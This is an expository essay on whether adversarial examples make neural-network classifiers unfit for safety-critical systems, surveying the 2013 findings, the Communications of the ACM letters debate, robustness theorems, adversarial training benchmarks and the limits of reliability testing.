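# Whether adversarial vulnerability shows that neural networks cannot be used in safety-critical systems

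## Adversarial examples and the argument for exclusion

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly, usually by computer search, so that the model gives a wrong output although a person sees no relevant change. For example, a model may label a photograph correctly, then label it "ostrich" after an alteration that no human viewer would notice. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. The models they studied were neural networks, which now perform most image recognition, so the finding raised the question of whether engineers may use a component with this weakness in a system whose failure can kill people.

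Several computer scientists have argued that adversarial vulnerability rules out, or nearly rules out, using neural networks in safety-critical systems. Readers can check their argument one premise at a time, but they first need to know what a neural network computes, what engineers demand of a system that can kill, and what the 2013 experiments found.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For images, the input is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three per pixel in a colour image), usually scaled so that 0 is black and 1 is white. A scanned digit of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. In symbols, a classifier is a function f from ℝᵐ to {1, …, k}, where m is the length of the input list and k is the number of labels.

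A neural network computes this function in layers. Each layer multiplies the list it receives by a table of numbers, the weights, adds a constant to every result, and passes each result through a simple non-linear function, often max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The last layer yields k scores, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Each step is easy to understand, but the number of weights makes the whole computation hard to follow. In AlexNet, a well-known image network from 2012 with 1,000 labels, one table has 9,216 by 4,096 entries, or nearly 38 million weights.

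A training algorithm sets those weights. *Learning Machine Learning*, a December 2018 column by Ted Lewis and Peter Denning in *Communications of the ACM*, describes this algorithm as in effect an automatic programmer. Developers gather a training set of many inputs with their correct labels. A loss function measures how wrong the network's scores are for a given input and label. The algorithm works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this until the loss is small. The weights then stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary function that always gives the same output for the same input.

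A neural network is trained so that it can correctly label inputs outside its training set. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably label similar colour pictures correctly, but it cannot label a fish as a fish if the training set contained no fish. Those results are easy to guess, but CSET warns that people cannot always tell by intuition which inputs will be meaningfully different for the model, and adversarial examples are the extreme case of this.

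### What makes a system safety-critical

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. Examples include the computers that move an airliner's control surfaces, the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a temperature or pressure leaves its permitted range, and a driverless car. "System" here means everything that acts together, including sensors, software, brakes or control rods, protective devices and people. A component is one part of the system, such as a network that labels the objects in a car's camera images.

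Engineers accept that a safety-critical system may sometimes fail, but they require its failure rate (failures per hour, per mile or per demand, under the conditions of actual use) to be below a stated bound. They also require assurance, which is justified confidence in that rate, documented before anyone's life depends on the system. A system without assurance can still run for years without hurting anyone. A critic of neural networks therefore only has to show that nobody had good grounds beforehand for expecting accidents to be rare, not that many accidents have happened.

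### The 2013 discovery

Arguments about why networks generalise had taken one thing for granted. If a network labels an image correctly, then a very similar image should get the same label, because tiny changes to pixel values do not turn one object into another. Szegedy and colleagues tested this by looking for the worst tiny change they could find. They took an image x that the network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label l, and searched for the smallest perturbation r (the change added to the input) that would produce the wrong label:

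minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The norm ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The first condition requires the network to assign the wrong label. The second keeps every pixel between black and white, so the result is still a valid image.

Solving this exactly is hard in general, so they solved an easier problem, minimising c|r| + loss(x + r, l). The first term is the size of the perturbation r, weighted by a number c, and the second is the network's loss measured against the wrong label l. They then varied c to search for a small r at which the label flipped. The method resembles training, except that it adjusts the image's pixels instead of the network's weights, and does so to make a wrong label more likely instead of the right one. Because the method is approximate, the nearest misclassified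 image may be closer to the original than the one it finds.

Szegedy and colleagues' search succeeded on every sample they tried, for each network they studied: several small ones for handwritten digits, AlexNet, and a network of about a billion parameters trained on YouTube images. For AlexNet, they show a column of correctly labelled photographs beside a column of photographs that look identical, all of which AlexNet labels "ostrich, Struthio camelus". They state that they chose the examples strictly at random. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508. If they measured this as in their digit experiments (as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1), it is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

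Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. One of the digit networks had a test error of 1.64%, and perturbations averaging 0.058 in size reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable for a person, the network labelled 51% of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and random sampling around an image will almost never find a harmful direction. The paper describes low-probability "pockets" that an optimiser finds easily.

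The vulnerability was not specific to one training run. The team split 60,000 digits into two halves, trained networks on each, and tested a network from the second half on adversarial examples made for a network from the first. At their original size, the examples had a rather weak effect, causing 5.9% errors, against 2.4% for noise of about the same size. Enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, they caused 43%, against 2.7% for noise. The vulnerability did not require depth either, since a linear classifier, with no layers between input and scores, was fooled at an average distortion of 0.062, about the same as the multi-layer networks.

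The abstract of "Intriguing properties of neural networks" says that deep networks learn input-output mappings that are "fairly discontinuous to a significant extent", a phrase that did much to shape the later debate. The paper's closing discussion is more tentative. It tries to explain how a network can do well on a test set when nearly every image in it has a misclassified near-twin. The researchers suggested that adversarial examples have such low probability that a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test case, much as there is a rational number close to any number. They added that they had no deep understanding of how often such inputs appear. If they were right, a machine in ordinary use may never meet an adversarial example, but anyone who searches for one will find it.

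People raised the safety question publicly almost at once. On the discussion site Slashdot in 2014, mikejuk, in *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net*, asked what happens when the network in a self-driving car mistakes a pedestrian for clear road. Some readers replied that the car gets another, slightly different image a few milliseconds later. Others pointed to the human brain, which one of them described as several neural nets and a voter. Another reader answered that several nets will sometimes be wrong together, and that a designer needs to know when.

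### The argument in five steps

Stated at full strength, the argument for exclusion runs as follows.

1. A network's output can change abruptly when its input barely changes.
2. A passed test is evidence about untested inputs only if the component behaves continuously between the inputs that engineers did test.
3. An understanding of the component's workings could take the place of continuity, but nobody can explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs.
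4. Engineers cannot assure a component that they can neither test nor understand, and they may not use an unassured component where failure kills.
5. Therefore engineers must keep neural networks out of safety-critical systems.

The second step needs the most explanation. Someone who has loaded a spring with 10 newtons and then with 20 can predict fairly well what it will do at 15 without testing it, because a spring's behavior does not change wildly between two nearby loads. Without some similar assurance about a neural network, an engineer learns from each test only how the network handles that one input. A camera can produce more distinct images than anyone could test in the lifetime of the universe. Steps 1 and 2 together are meant to show that testing cannot give engineers confidence in the network.

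Step 3 rules out the alternative of trusting a network by inspecting it. Engineers trust conventional programs whose output jumps, such as a thermostat's program or any other with an "if" in it, because they can read the code and see where the jumps are. "Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence", a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, makes a similar contrast about repair. According to the column, an operator can find and fix the code that made a conventional program give a wrong output, but a network's operator has a matrix of weights that may run to gigabytes and no idea how any of them bears on the mistake. Unlike the steps before and after it, this step describes what researchers can do at present, and they may get better at it.

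Step 4 makes two claims. The first is that testing and understanding are the only ways to get assurance. If there were a third way, such as a mathematical proof that a network's output cannot change within a certain distance of a given input, the argument would fail at this step even if steps 1 to 3 were true. The second claim is about what engineers may do with components, but the argument's conclusion is about systems.

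### Who has held it

The five steps are reconstructed from claims that several people made, mostly on the letters page of *Communications of the ACM* in 2019. No single author set them out in this order, and these people differ considerably in how far they take the argument.

Lewis and Denning began the exchange with their 2018 column. They wrote that networks were coming into use for medical diagnosis and that some military strategists were talking of using them for automatic fire control, and they asked how anyone could know that a network's response to a new input would not cause a catastrophe. Their answer was "we cannot". They called the learned programs "enormous, incomprehensible matrices of weights" and saw no more hope of working out what the weights mean than of reading a person's motives from a scan of the brain's connections. This is a strong form of step 3, but they did not conclude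 that networks should be excluded. They wrote that, for the time being, people can only experiment with a network on untrained inputs and build up trust slowly. On a strict reading of step 2, such experiments would not help, because results on some inputs would give no evidence about others.

In a February 2019 letter to Communications of the ACM, David Parnas, who has worked on software design since 1969, warned that a trained network "may fail unexpectedly" on data radically different from its training set. He also claimed that conventional hardware and software can reproduce the behaviour of any neural network. This does not show that an *understandable* program could always do the job. A trained network is already a list of multiplications and additions, which any programmer can copy out in a conventional language, and the copy would be just as opaque as the original. If an understandable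 program could always replace a network, society would lose very little by excluding networks. Lewis and Denning largely agreed with Parnas, but thought that people will accept a solution they do not understand if it comes quickly enough. They mentioned AlphaGo, which reached grandmaster level at Go by playing against itself, whereas programmers had needed years to build a chess machine by hand.

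The sharpest letter, "A Case Against Mission-Critical Applications of Machine Learning", appeared in Communications of the ACM in August 2019. Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun, of Wollongong in Australia, wrote that earlier warnings had been too mild because they concerned unusual inputs. They argued that networks also fail in normal situations, on data extremely similar to the training set. In their own test, one or two stray points in the data from a laser range sensor were enough to make a real driving program miss an obstacle. From this they inferred "a case against mission critical applications of machine learning techniques", which is somewhat weaker than a ban. They offer evidence for step 1 and assert something near step 5, but leave the steps between, about continuity and explanation, to the reader.

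Lewis and Denning replied, "We agree completely", but their argument was more cautious. They wrote that examples of fragility keep turning up and cast doubt on whether deep networks can be trusted in safety-critical applications. They recalled a network that read a stop sign as a speed limit sign after a change to a few pixels. They also gave Parnas's reason for preferring skilled programmers, which is that people can verify a programmer's work and fix its bugs. That reason is close to the first half of step 4.

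Parnas's reply in August extended Zhou and Sun's point beyond neural networks and machine learning. He wrote that the danger exists "whenever a program's precise behavior is not known to its developers". He argued that developers of safety-critical products must know exactly what those products will do in all circumstances. Neural network researchers had told him, with apparent pride, that their devices sometimes surprised them, and he thought a good engineer would feel shame. He conceded that developers in general rarely know their products this well, because they build systems that are so complex and badly structured.

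Parnas's argument differs from the one about adversarial examples and does not rely on steps 1 and 2. It would exclude even a perfectly smooth network if its developers did not understand it, and would admit a network whose output jumps abruptly if they did. It would also exclude a good deal of conventional software, as Parnas more or less says himself. Anyone who wants to use his standard against neural networks in particular has to explain why conventional programs that fall short of it should still be allowed.

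Parnas is also less absolute than the letters alone suggest. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, in Communications of the ACM, he told a reader of an earlier article that he worried about programs designed by AI methods "rather than based on solid mathematical models", which he expected to be untrustworthy. But *My Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Parnas, 2018), the slides of a talk in Montreal, set conditions for using heuristics, rules of thumb that often work and sometimes do not, and he counted machine-learning algorithms among them. A heuristic is acceptable when the correctness of the program's results does not depend on the heuristic's choices. This holds when the specification allows several acceptable solutions and the heuristic only picks one or orders them for presentation. It also holds when the heuristic speeds up a search without being able to change what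 the search finds. He advised using physics and mathematics to guarantee correctness, and collected data to optimise performance.

That rule would allow a network in a safety-critical system, provided that nothing vital depended on its being right. So Parnas, the strictest of the letter writers, objects to *relying* on a network, and step 5 as written is a stronger claim than his. The 2020 column does not reach step 5 either. It gives the most vivid version of step 1, that what a person sees as a small continuous change is for the network "a discontinuous jump to a new state". It then reports that researchers are looking for ways to make small input changes produce only small output changes, and leaves the dilemma unresolved.

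The main counterargument is that step 4 is based on confusing a component with a system. Engineers have to assure the aircraft, reactor or car as a whole, and they can build it in layers around a part they do not trust so that no single bad output causes harm. For example, they can add a guard, a separate component that checks the part's output and can override it.

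## Continuity: whether a network's outputs really jump

Critics often summarize step 1 of the argument for exclusion, the claim about abrupt changes in output, by calling neural networks "discontinuous". They have found a real defect, but this is the wrong word for it. In the mathematical sense, the scores inside a classifier are continuous. The label does jump, but so do the labels of every other classifier and the outputs of much equipment that engineers already trust.

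### Continuous scores, steep slopes

A function f is continuous at an input x if small enough changes to x produce changes in the output as small as anyone likes. In symbols, for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that ‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ < ε whenever ‖r‖ < δ. Since δ may have to be arbitrarily small, a continuous function can still be extremely steep.

The Lipschitz constant measures that steepness. It is the smallest number L for which

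‖f(x + r) − f(x)‖ ≤ L‖r‖ for all x and r.

If a function's Lipschitz constant L is 2, its output never moves more than twice as far as its input. Any function with a finite Lipschitz constant is continuous, because δ = ε/L satisfies the definition of continuity for every ε.

A network of linear layers and rectifiers has a finite Lipschitz constant. Multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights W stretches distances by at most a fixed factor ‖W‖, the table's largest singular value. Adding a constant doesn't change distances. The rectifier max(0, z) never pushes two numbers further apart, because two positive numbers keep their distance, two negative numbers both become zero, and a positive and a negative number move closer together. Each layer's constant is therefore at most ‖W‖. Each layer acts on the previous layer's output, so the network's constant is at most the product of the layers'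 constants.

Szegedy and colleagues calculated these factors for AlexNet. They are 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, which apply the same small table of weights at every position in the image, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three layers after them. Their product is 792,792, leaving out the factors for AlexNet's pooling and normalisation layers. Under this bound, a change of length 1 in the image could shift the scores by almost 800,000.

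A bound that large guarantees practically nothing. Suppose the winning label leads the runner-up by 10 points. The gap between two scores can shrink by at most √2 × L × ‖r‖, so the label cannot change if ‖r‖ is below 10/(√2 × 792,792), or about 0.000009. But the smallest change an image file can record, raising or lowering a single pixel value by one of its 256 brightness levels, has a length of about 0.004. That is more than 400 times the limit, so the guarantee covers no stored image except the original.

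This product does not prove that AlexNet is that steep. Each factor describes a layer's most sensitive direction, and the network would reach the product only if these directions lined up through all eight layers. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds would rule adversarial examples out, but large ones do not show that any exist. The slides of a 2014 talk at Carnegie Mellon, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, add that a Lipschitz constant is a global property. A function can be very steep far from real photographs and gentle around every one of them. The evidence that AlexNet is steep near real photographs comes instead from the 2013 searches.

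Steepness of this kind does not require large weights. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, treat it as a case of ill-conditioning, numerical analysts' term for when a small change in a calculation's input changes its result a lot. Their simplest example is a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs. An attacker who may change each input by at most ε changes each by the full ε, using the sign of its weight to choose the harmful direction. The score then changes by n × ε × (the average size of a weight). For a digit image with 784 pixels, weights of size 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the score changes by 3.9. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.14. The attacker's advantage is therefore a factor of √n, here 28, which grows with the number of pixels. This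 largely explains why random noise did so little damage in the 2013 experiments.

### Every classifier jumps somewhere

The scores may be continuous, but no classifier can choose its label continuously. If a photograph of a cat is gradually blended into a photograph of a dog, the classifier returns one label from its list at every stage. It starts with "cat" and ends with "dog", so the label must change somewhere along the way, and near that point there are arbitrarily similar images with different labels. The argument requires only that the classifier uses at least two labels and that an unbroken path leads from any image to any other (mathematicians call such a set of inputs connected). It therefore also applies to a perfect classifier, or to a person who has to choose a label.

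So step 1 is true of labels, but it is also true of many devices that nobody wants to ban. A relay closes when its coil current reaches a certain value, a reactor's protection equipment trips at a set pressure, and an autopilot changes mode at a set altitude. Each turns a smoothly varying measurement into one of a few actions. A rule that excluded every component whose output jumps would also exclude these devices and most guards.

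Leslie Lamport's *Buridan's Principle* (1984) argues that no device can make a discrete decision about a continuously varying input within a bounded time. The name comes from the ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the bales are at positions 0 and 1, and A(x) is the ass's position after some fixed time if it started at x. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so A(0) = 0 and A(1) = 1. Physical systems behave continuously, so A must take every value between 0 and 1, which means that for some starting points the ass is still between the bales when time runs out. Waiting longer shrinks this range of starting points but never removes it.

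The same reasoning applies to a driver at an unguarded railway crossing. A driver who arrives early enough crosses before the train, and one who arrives after the train has reached the crossing waits. A small range of arrival times in between leaves the car on the track when the train comes. A rule such as "if in doubt, stop" does not help, because the driver then has to decide whether he is in doubt. Random noise does not help either, because it is as likely to move a driver into the fatal range as out of it.

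Computer engineers met this problem in practice. A processor has to check whether an outside device has raised a signal, and it may do so just as the voltage is changing. If 0 volts means "no" and 5 volts means "yes", it may read 2.5 volts, which some of its circuits treat as a no and others as a yes. Lamport thinks this probably made some early systems fail once or twice a week. Designers solved the problem by allowing more time for the decision. In a well-designed circuit, the probability of still being undecided falls exponentially with time, so a processor that decides a few instructions later almost never fails this way. The failure remains possible, but it is much rarer than other kinds, which is enough for safety engineering.

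### The charge restated

Engineers can tolerate these jumps because they happen in borderline cases. Lamport points out that indecision arises when either choice would be acceptable. The processor can handle the signal now or one instruction later, with little difference. Similarly, a reactor that trips slightly below its set pressure loses some output but harms nobody. These cases are borderline because the designer has put the boundary where the right answer changes, or slightly to the cautious side.

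Adversarial examples do not fit this pattern. The photographs that AlexNet labelled "ostrich" were not borderline ostriches. The correct objection to neural networks is therefore that their boundaries lie too close to ordinary inputs, in places where the right answer does not change. We can make this precise by letting d(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest input that the network labels differently, and h(x) the distance from x to the nearest input that a careful person would label differently. For a good classifier, the two would be about equal. In the 2013 experiments, d(x) was far smaller than h(x) for every image the team tried. The Carnegie Mellon slides describe the classifier as not "perceptually continuous", which is close to this idea.

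This version of step 1 is true of ordinarily trained networks but not of thermostats. Because it is a claim about distances, people can measure how bad the problem is and try to reduce it. The slides suggest that the problem arises partly because ten million training images are very few for a space with so many dimensions, which leaves large gaps around each image. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the images but does not directly control what happens in the gaps.

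### Adversarial training

The most successful remedy so far is to make the training algorithm look into those gaps. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training images, whereas adversarial training minimises the average of the *worst* loss near each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the goal as

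minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 ]

Here θ is the weights of the network f, y is the correct label of image x, and L is the loss. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, so the condition allows every value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale.

The inner maximum is too hard to find exactly, so the algorithm approximates it with a short attack. It starts from a small random perturbation and works out, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. It moves every value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, trims any total change larger than 8/255 back to that limit, and repeats this ten times. It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked image. A round of training takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

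Researchers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after an attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and others maintain the main public comparison, RobustBench, which uses a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper limit on the true figure, since a better attack could lower it. Many defences have failed under stronger attacks. On the RobustBench leaderboard of late 2020, four published defences scored between 0.00% and 1.35%.

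Adversarially trained networks held up much better. The usual test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with changes of up to 8/255 of the full range to each pixel value. On *RobustBench*, the leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, a well-known 2018 network labeled 44.04% of attacked images correctly, and the best network of late 2020 labeled 65.87% correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues' network tops the current list with 73.71%. An ordinarily trained network on the same list labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.00% of attacked ones.

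That record dates from 2024 and seems to have stood since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same network first on CIFAR-10, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found no network on RobustBench newer than 2024, although better ones may exist elsewhere. However, Bunzel credits a rival, MeanSparse, with 75.28%. Croce and colleagues list what appears to be that network at 73.10%, perhaps because they record the result of the strongest known attack.

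More computing power is unlikely to close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of artificial data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. They also showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimate that people would also score only about 90% on the test, because about a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original label. On pictures this small, a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter what a person sees. A perfect score is therefore the wrong target. The best network falls about 26 points short of a perfect score but only about 16 points short of people, or roughly one image in six.

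Making a network robust also lowers its ordinary accuracy on images harder than digits. When Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small digit network in 2013, its error fell from 1.6% to below 1.2%. For harder images, Bunzel compared 186 robust networks with ordinarily trained ones, matching the designs as closely as possible. The table gives the mean loss of accuracy for the three tests that limit the change to each pixel value, alongside the most robust network on Croce and colleagues' list. ImageNet is a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

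| Test and largest change | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of that network | Best ordinary accuracy of any network | Mean cost of robustness, similar designs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 99.50% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% | 96.08% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 91.00% | 8.5 points |

About half of Bunzel's matches are approximate. With exact matches only, the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points and the other two hardly change. Error rates may be more useful to a safety engineer than accuracies. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the most robust network makes about twelve times as many mistakes as the most accurate one (6.3% against 0.5%), so it is the worse choice if nobody is attacking the system.

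Some methods reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, reaches 95.19% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% on attacked ones, giving up four points of robustness for a point and a half of accuracy. But robustness to small pixel changes does not always carry over to other changes. When Croce and colleagues added heavy artificial fog to images, an ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained networks labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. They report that adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

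### Theorems on unavoidable vulnerability

Because robust accuracy has risen so slowly, some mathematicians have asked whether any classifier could do much better. Several theorems appear to show that some vulnerability is unavoidable, but how far they apply to real images depends on their assumptions.

Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example in which even a perfect classifier is vulnerable to small changes in its input. The inputs are random points on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the right label is A in the northern hemisphere and B in the southern. The squares of the n coordinates add up to 1, so the square of the height x₁ is 1/n on average. By Markov's inequality, |x₁| reaches n^(−1/4) with probability at most 1/√n. In 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% of the inputs therefore lie within a height of 0.1 of the equator, and a small push will carry them across.

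But in this example the push also changes the right answer. Nearly all the inputs are true borderline cases, like a pressure just below the trip point, so the example does not support the restated charge. Photographs are different because people still recognise a dog after changes far larger than those that fool a network.

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues covers any classifier at all, neural or not. In their University of Maryland summary they assume that pixel values run from 0 to 1 and that the images of a class follow a probability density that nowhere exceeds a number U. Pick a random image from the class. With probability at least

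1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2π)

the classifier either mislabels it or gives a different label to some image within Euclidean distance ε. (The theorem has to leave out labels that cover more than half of all possible images, since a classifier that always answers "dog" has no boundaries at all.) If U is 1 and ε is 1, the probability is above 99%. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of length 1 averages less than one brightness level per pixel value.

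The formula's guarantee depends on U, however, which equals 1 only if the class is spread evenly over all possible images, almost all of which look like static. If the images of a class use only half the range of each of their n pixel values, U is at least 2ⁿ, and the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 0.47√n, an average change of nearly half the brightness scale. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that U grows with the number of pixels for very simple classes. Their experiments suggest that U may be much lower for complex ones, which leaves open whether the theorem guarantees anything useful about real photographs.

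Other results in the survey concern the loss of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution of data for which any highly accurate classifier must be vulnerable to small changes. So some of the losses that Bunzel measured may come from the task itself rather than from poor training methods. But nobody has shown that photographs resemble that distribution, and Bastounis and colleagues concede that a gap remains between the rigorous results and practical computation.

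Two further theorems suggest that vulnerability is not inherent in neural networks. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić proved that, for any fixed depth and layer sizes, there are data with well-separated classes on which every accurate network of that size is fragile, but a larger network is both accurate and stable. In a 2023 paper, Bastounis and others constructed data, for a given network design, on which some perfectly accurate networks are fragile and others are robust, even though their weights can be arbitrarily close together. An engineer could not tell the fragile networks from the robust ones by their accuracy, and might not be able to by comparing their weights.

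## Testing: what passed tests show about untested inputs

If a fragile network and a robust one can be equally accurate, an engineer can infer little from good test results about inputs near the tested ones. Step 2 of the argument for exclusion is the stronger claim that, without continuity, a passed test is evidence only about the tested input. This is roughly right for interpolation, but engineers have other ways of reasoning from tests.

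### Interpolation on a grid

Suppose a gauge turns a pressure x between 0 and 1 into a reading f(x), and the correct reading is g(x). An engineer tests the gauge at evenly spaced pressures, a distance s apart, and finds it wrong by at most e each time. Every untested pressure lies within s/2 of a tested one. If f has Lipschitz constant L (its greatest steepness) and g has Lipschitz constant M, then between a test and its neighbours f can move by at most Ls/2 and g by at most Ms/2. So

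|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ e + (L + M)s/2 for every x from 0 to 1.

With L = M = 1, the untested pressures add only about 0.01 to the possible error, so 100 tests are enough to limit the error on infinitely many inputs.

The engineer has to know L, though, and cannot get it from tests alone, because a narrow spike could lie between two grid points. L comes from physics or from how the gauge was built, so even here the tests are useful only in combination with knowledge of the device.

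The method also becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. With 100 values per input, a device with five inputs needs 100⁵, or 10 billion, tests. A computer that runs a million tests a second finishes those in under three hours. Ten inputs need 10²⁰ tests, which would take about three million years on the same computer. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs and needs 10³⁰¹⁰⁵⁶ tests. Testing only the lowest and highest values of each input would still take more than 10⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ tests.

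Grid testing could not cover all the inputs to an image classifier even if the classifier's output were continuous and changed only gradually with the input, mainly because there are too many possible images. With a low Lipschitz constant, each test result would also apply to a small region around the tested image. But two photographs of the same street taken a second apart can differ in most of their pixel values, so the second may well fall outside the region around the first.

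### Parnas's argument of 1985

The idea behind step 2 predates the debate about neural networks and was originally about ordinary software. In June 1985 David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the computers for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) collects the eight short essays he submitted with his resignation. The first explains why software in general is less reliable than other engineering products.

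Parnas wrote that continuous functions describe analogue devices, which "can contain no hidden surprises" because small changes in their inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in their outputs. Engineers use mathematics to rule out surprises and tests to check that the parts stay within their normal operating range. Early digital devices lacked this continuity but had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively. Software has too many states to test, little repetition and no continuity. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove.

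Littlewood and Strigini (1993) add in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software lacks safety margins. A bridge builder can design for twice the expected load and then trust the bridge under the normal load, because bridges fail when some identifiable quantity, such as load, gets too large. Software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so there is usually no such quantity for its designers to build a margin around.

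Neural networks do not fit neatly into Parnas's scheme. A network's scores are continuous, like an analogue device's outputs, but ordinary training does not guarantee that they change gradually enough for small changes in input to produce "correspondingly small changes" in output. In practice, then, a passed test does not show how the network will behave on nearby untested inputs. The same is true of the software in an airliner's flight controls, so if this limitation were enough to exclude a component, it would exclude that software too.

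Parnas did not draw that conclusion. He had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. His case against the missile shield also depended on the facts that nobody could test it under realistic conditions before a war, nobody could know the characteristics of the enemy's weapons and decoys in advance, and the battle would be too short for repairs. For software in general, he offered two partial remedies, both of which involve understanding a program rather than testing it. Programmers can divide a program into small modules that a person can analyse completely, and use mathematical logic, which can handle discontinuous functions. He thought neither remedy was yet good enough for large systems.

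### What random tests can establish

As worded, step 2 is false, because a random sample is evidence about the things it leaves out. A pollster can estimate the opinions of people who weren't asked, even if opinions don't vary smoothly from one house to the next. Similarly, a tester can draw inputs at random from the operational profile (the probability distribution of inputs in use) and count the failures. A component that fails on one input in 1,000 would pass 3,000 such tests in a row only about 5% of the time, so 3,000 passes are good evidence that it fails less often than that. The calculation does not assume continuity, and it is the same whether each input has five values or 150,528.

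A random test estimates how often a network fails, but passing one doesn't rule out failing inputs. This is why a digit-recognition network in the 2013 experiments could withstand random noise and still fail under smaller, deliberately chosen perturbations. Where nobody is searching for failing inputs, this limitation matters little, because the harm depends on how often the network fails in use.

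But that rate has to be very low. Aviation authorities require that catastrophic failures of an aircraft type be "not anticipated" during the whole life of all aircraft of that type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts this life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which leads to a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini, even this target leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

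To see what testing contributes, suppose a system fails at an unknown constant rate λ per hour, so that it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). A tester who knows nothing else treats all values of λ as equally likely at the start. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

∫ e^(−λ(t₀ + t)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t),

where both integrals run from zero to infinity. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for 1,000 more, about one chance in a thousand of running for a million more, and one in a million of running for a billion.

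For a system to have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, it must first pass a billion hours of testing without failure, which is about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would be expected after 114 years, and they note that test budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

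Their figures look worse still for a component that handles a stream of images. At ten inputs a second, if every wrong output counted as a failure, the requirement would allow a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. A tester would have to check hundreds of trillions of images, each with a correct label, to expect even one failure at that rate. No camera network comes near it. (A single misread frame need not crash a car, of course, which is one reason for setting requirements on the system rather than on each output.)

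Repairing each fault that testing finds improves a program more and more slowly, because the frequent faults show up first and the rest are rarer and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini examined the failure record of a command-and-control program under test. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the program's estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six programs to estimate how long it would take to meet their reliability requirement. Finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, even on the generous assumption that the early trend continued unchanged.

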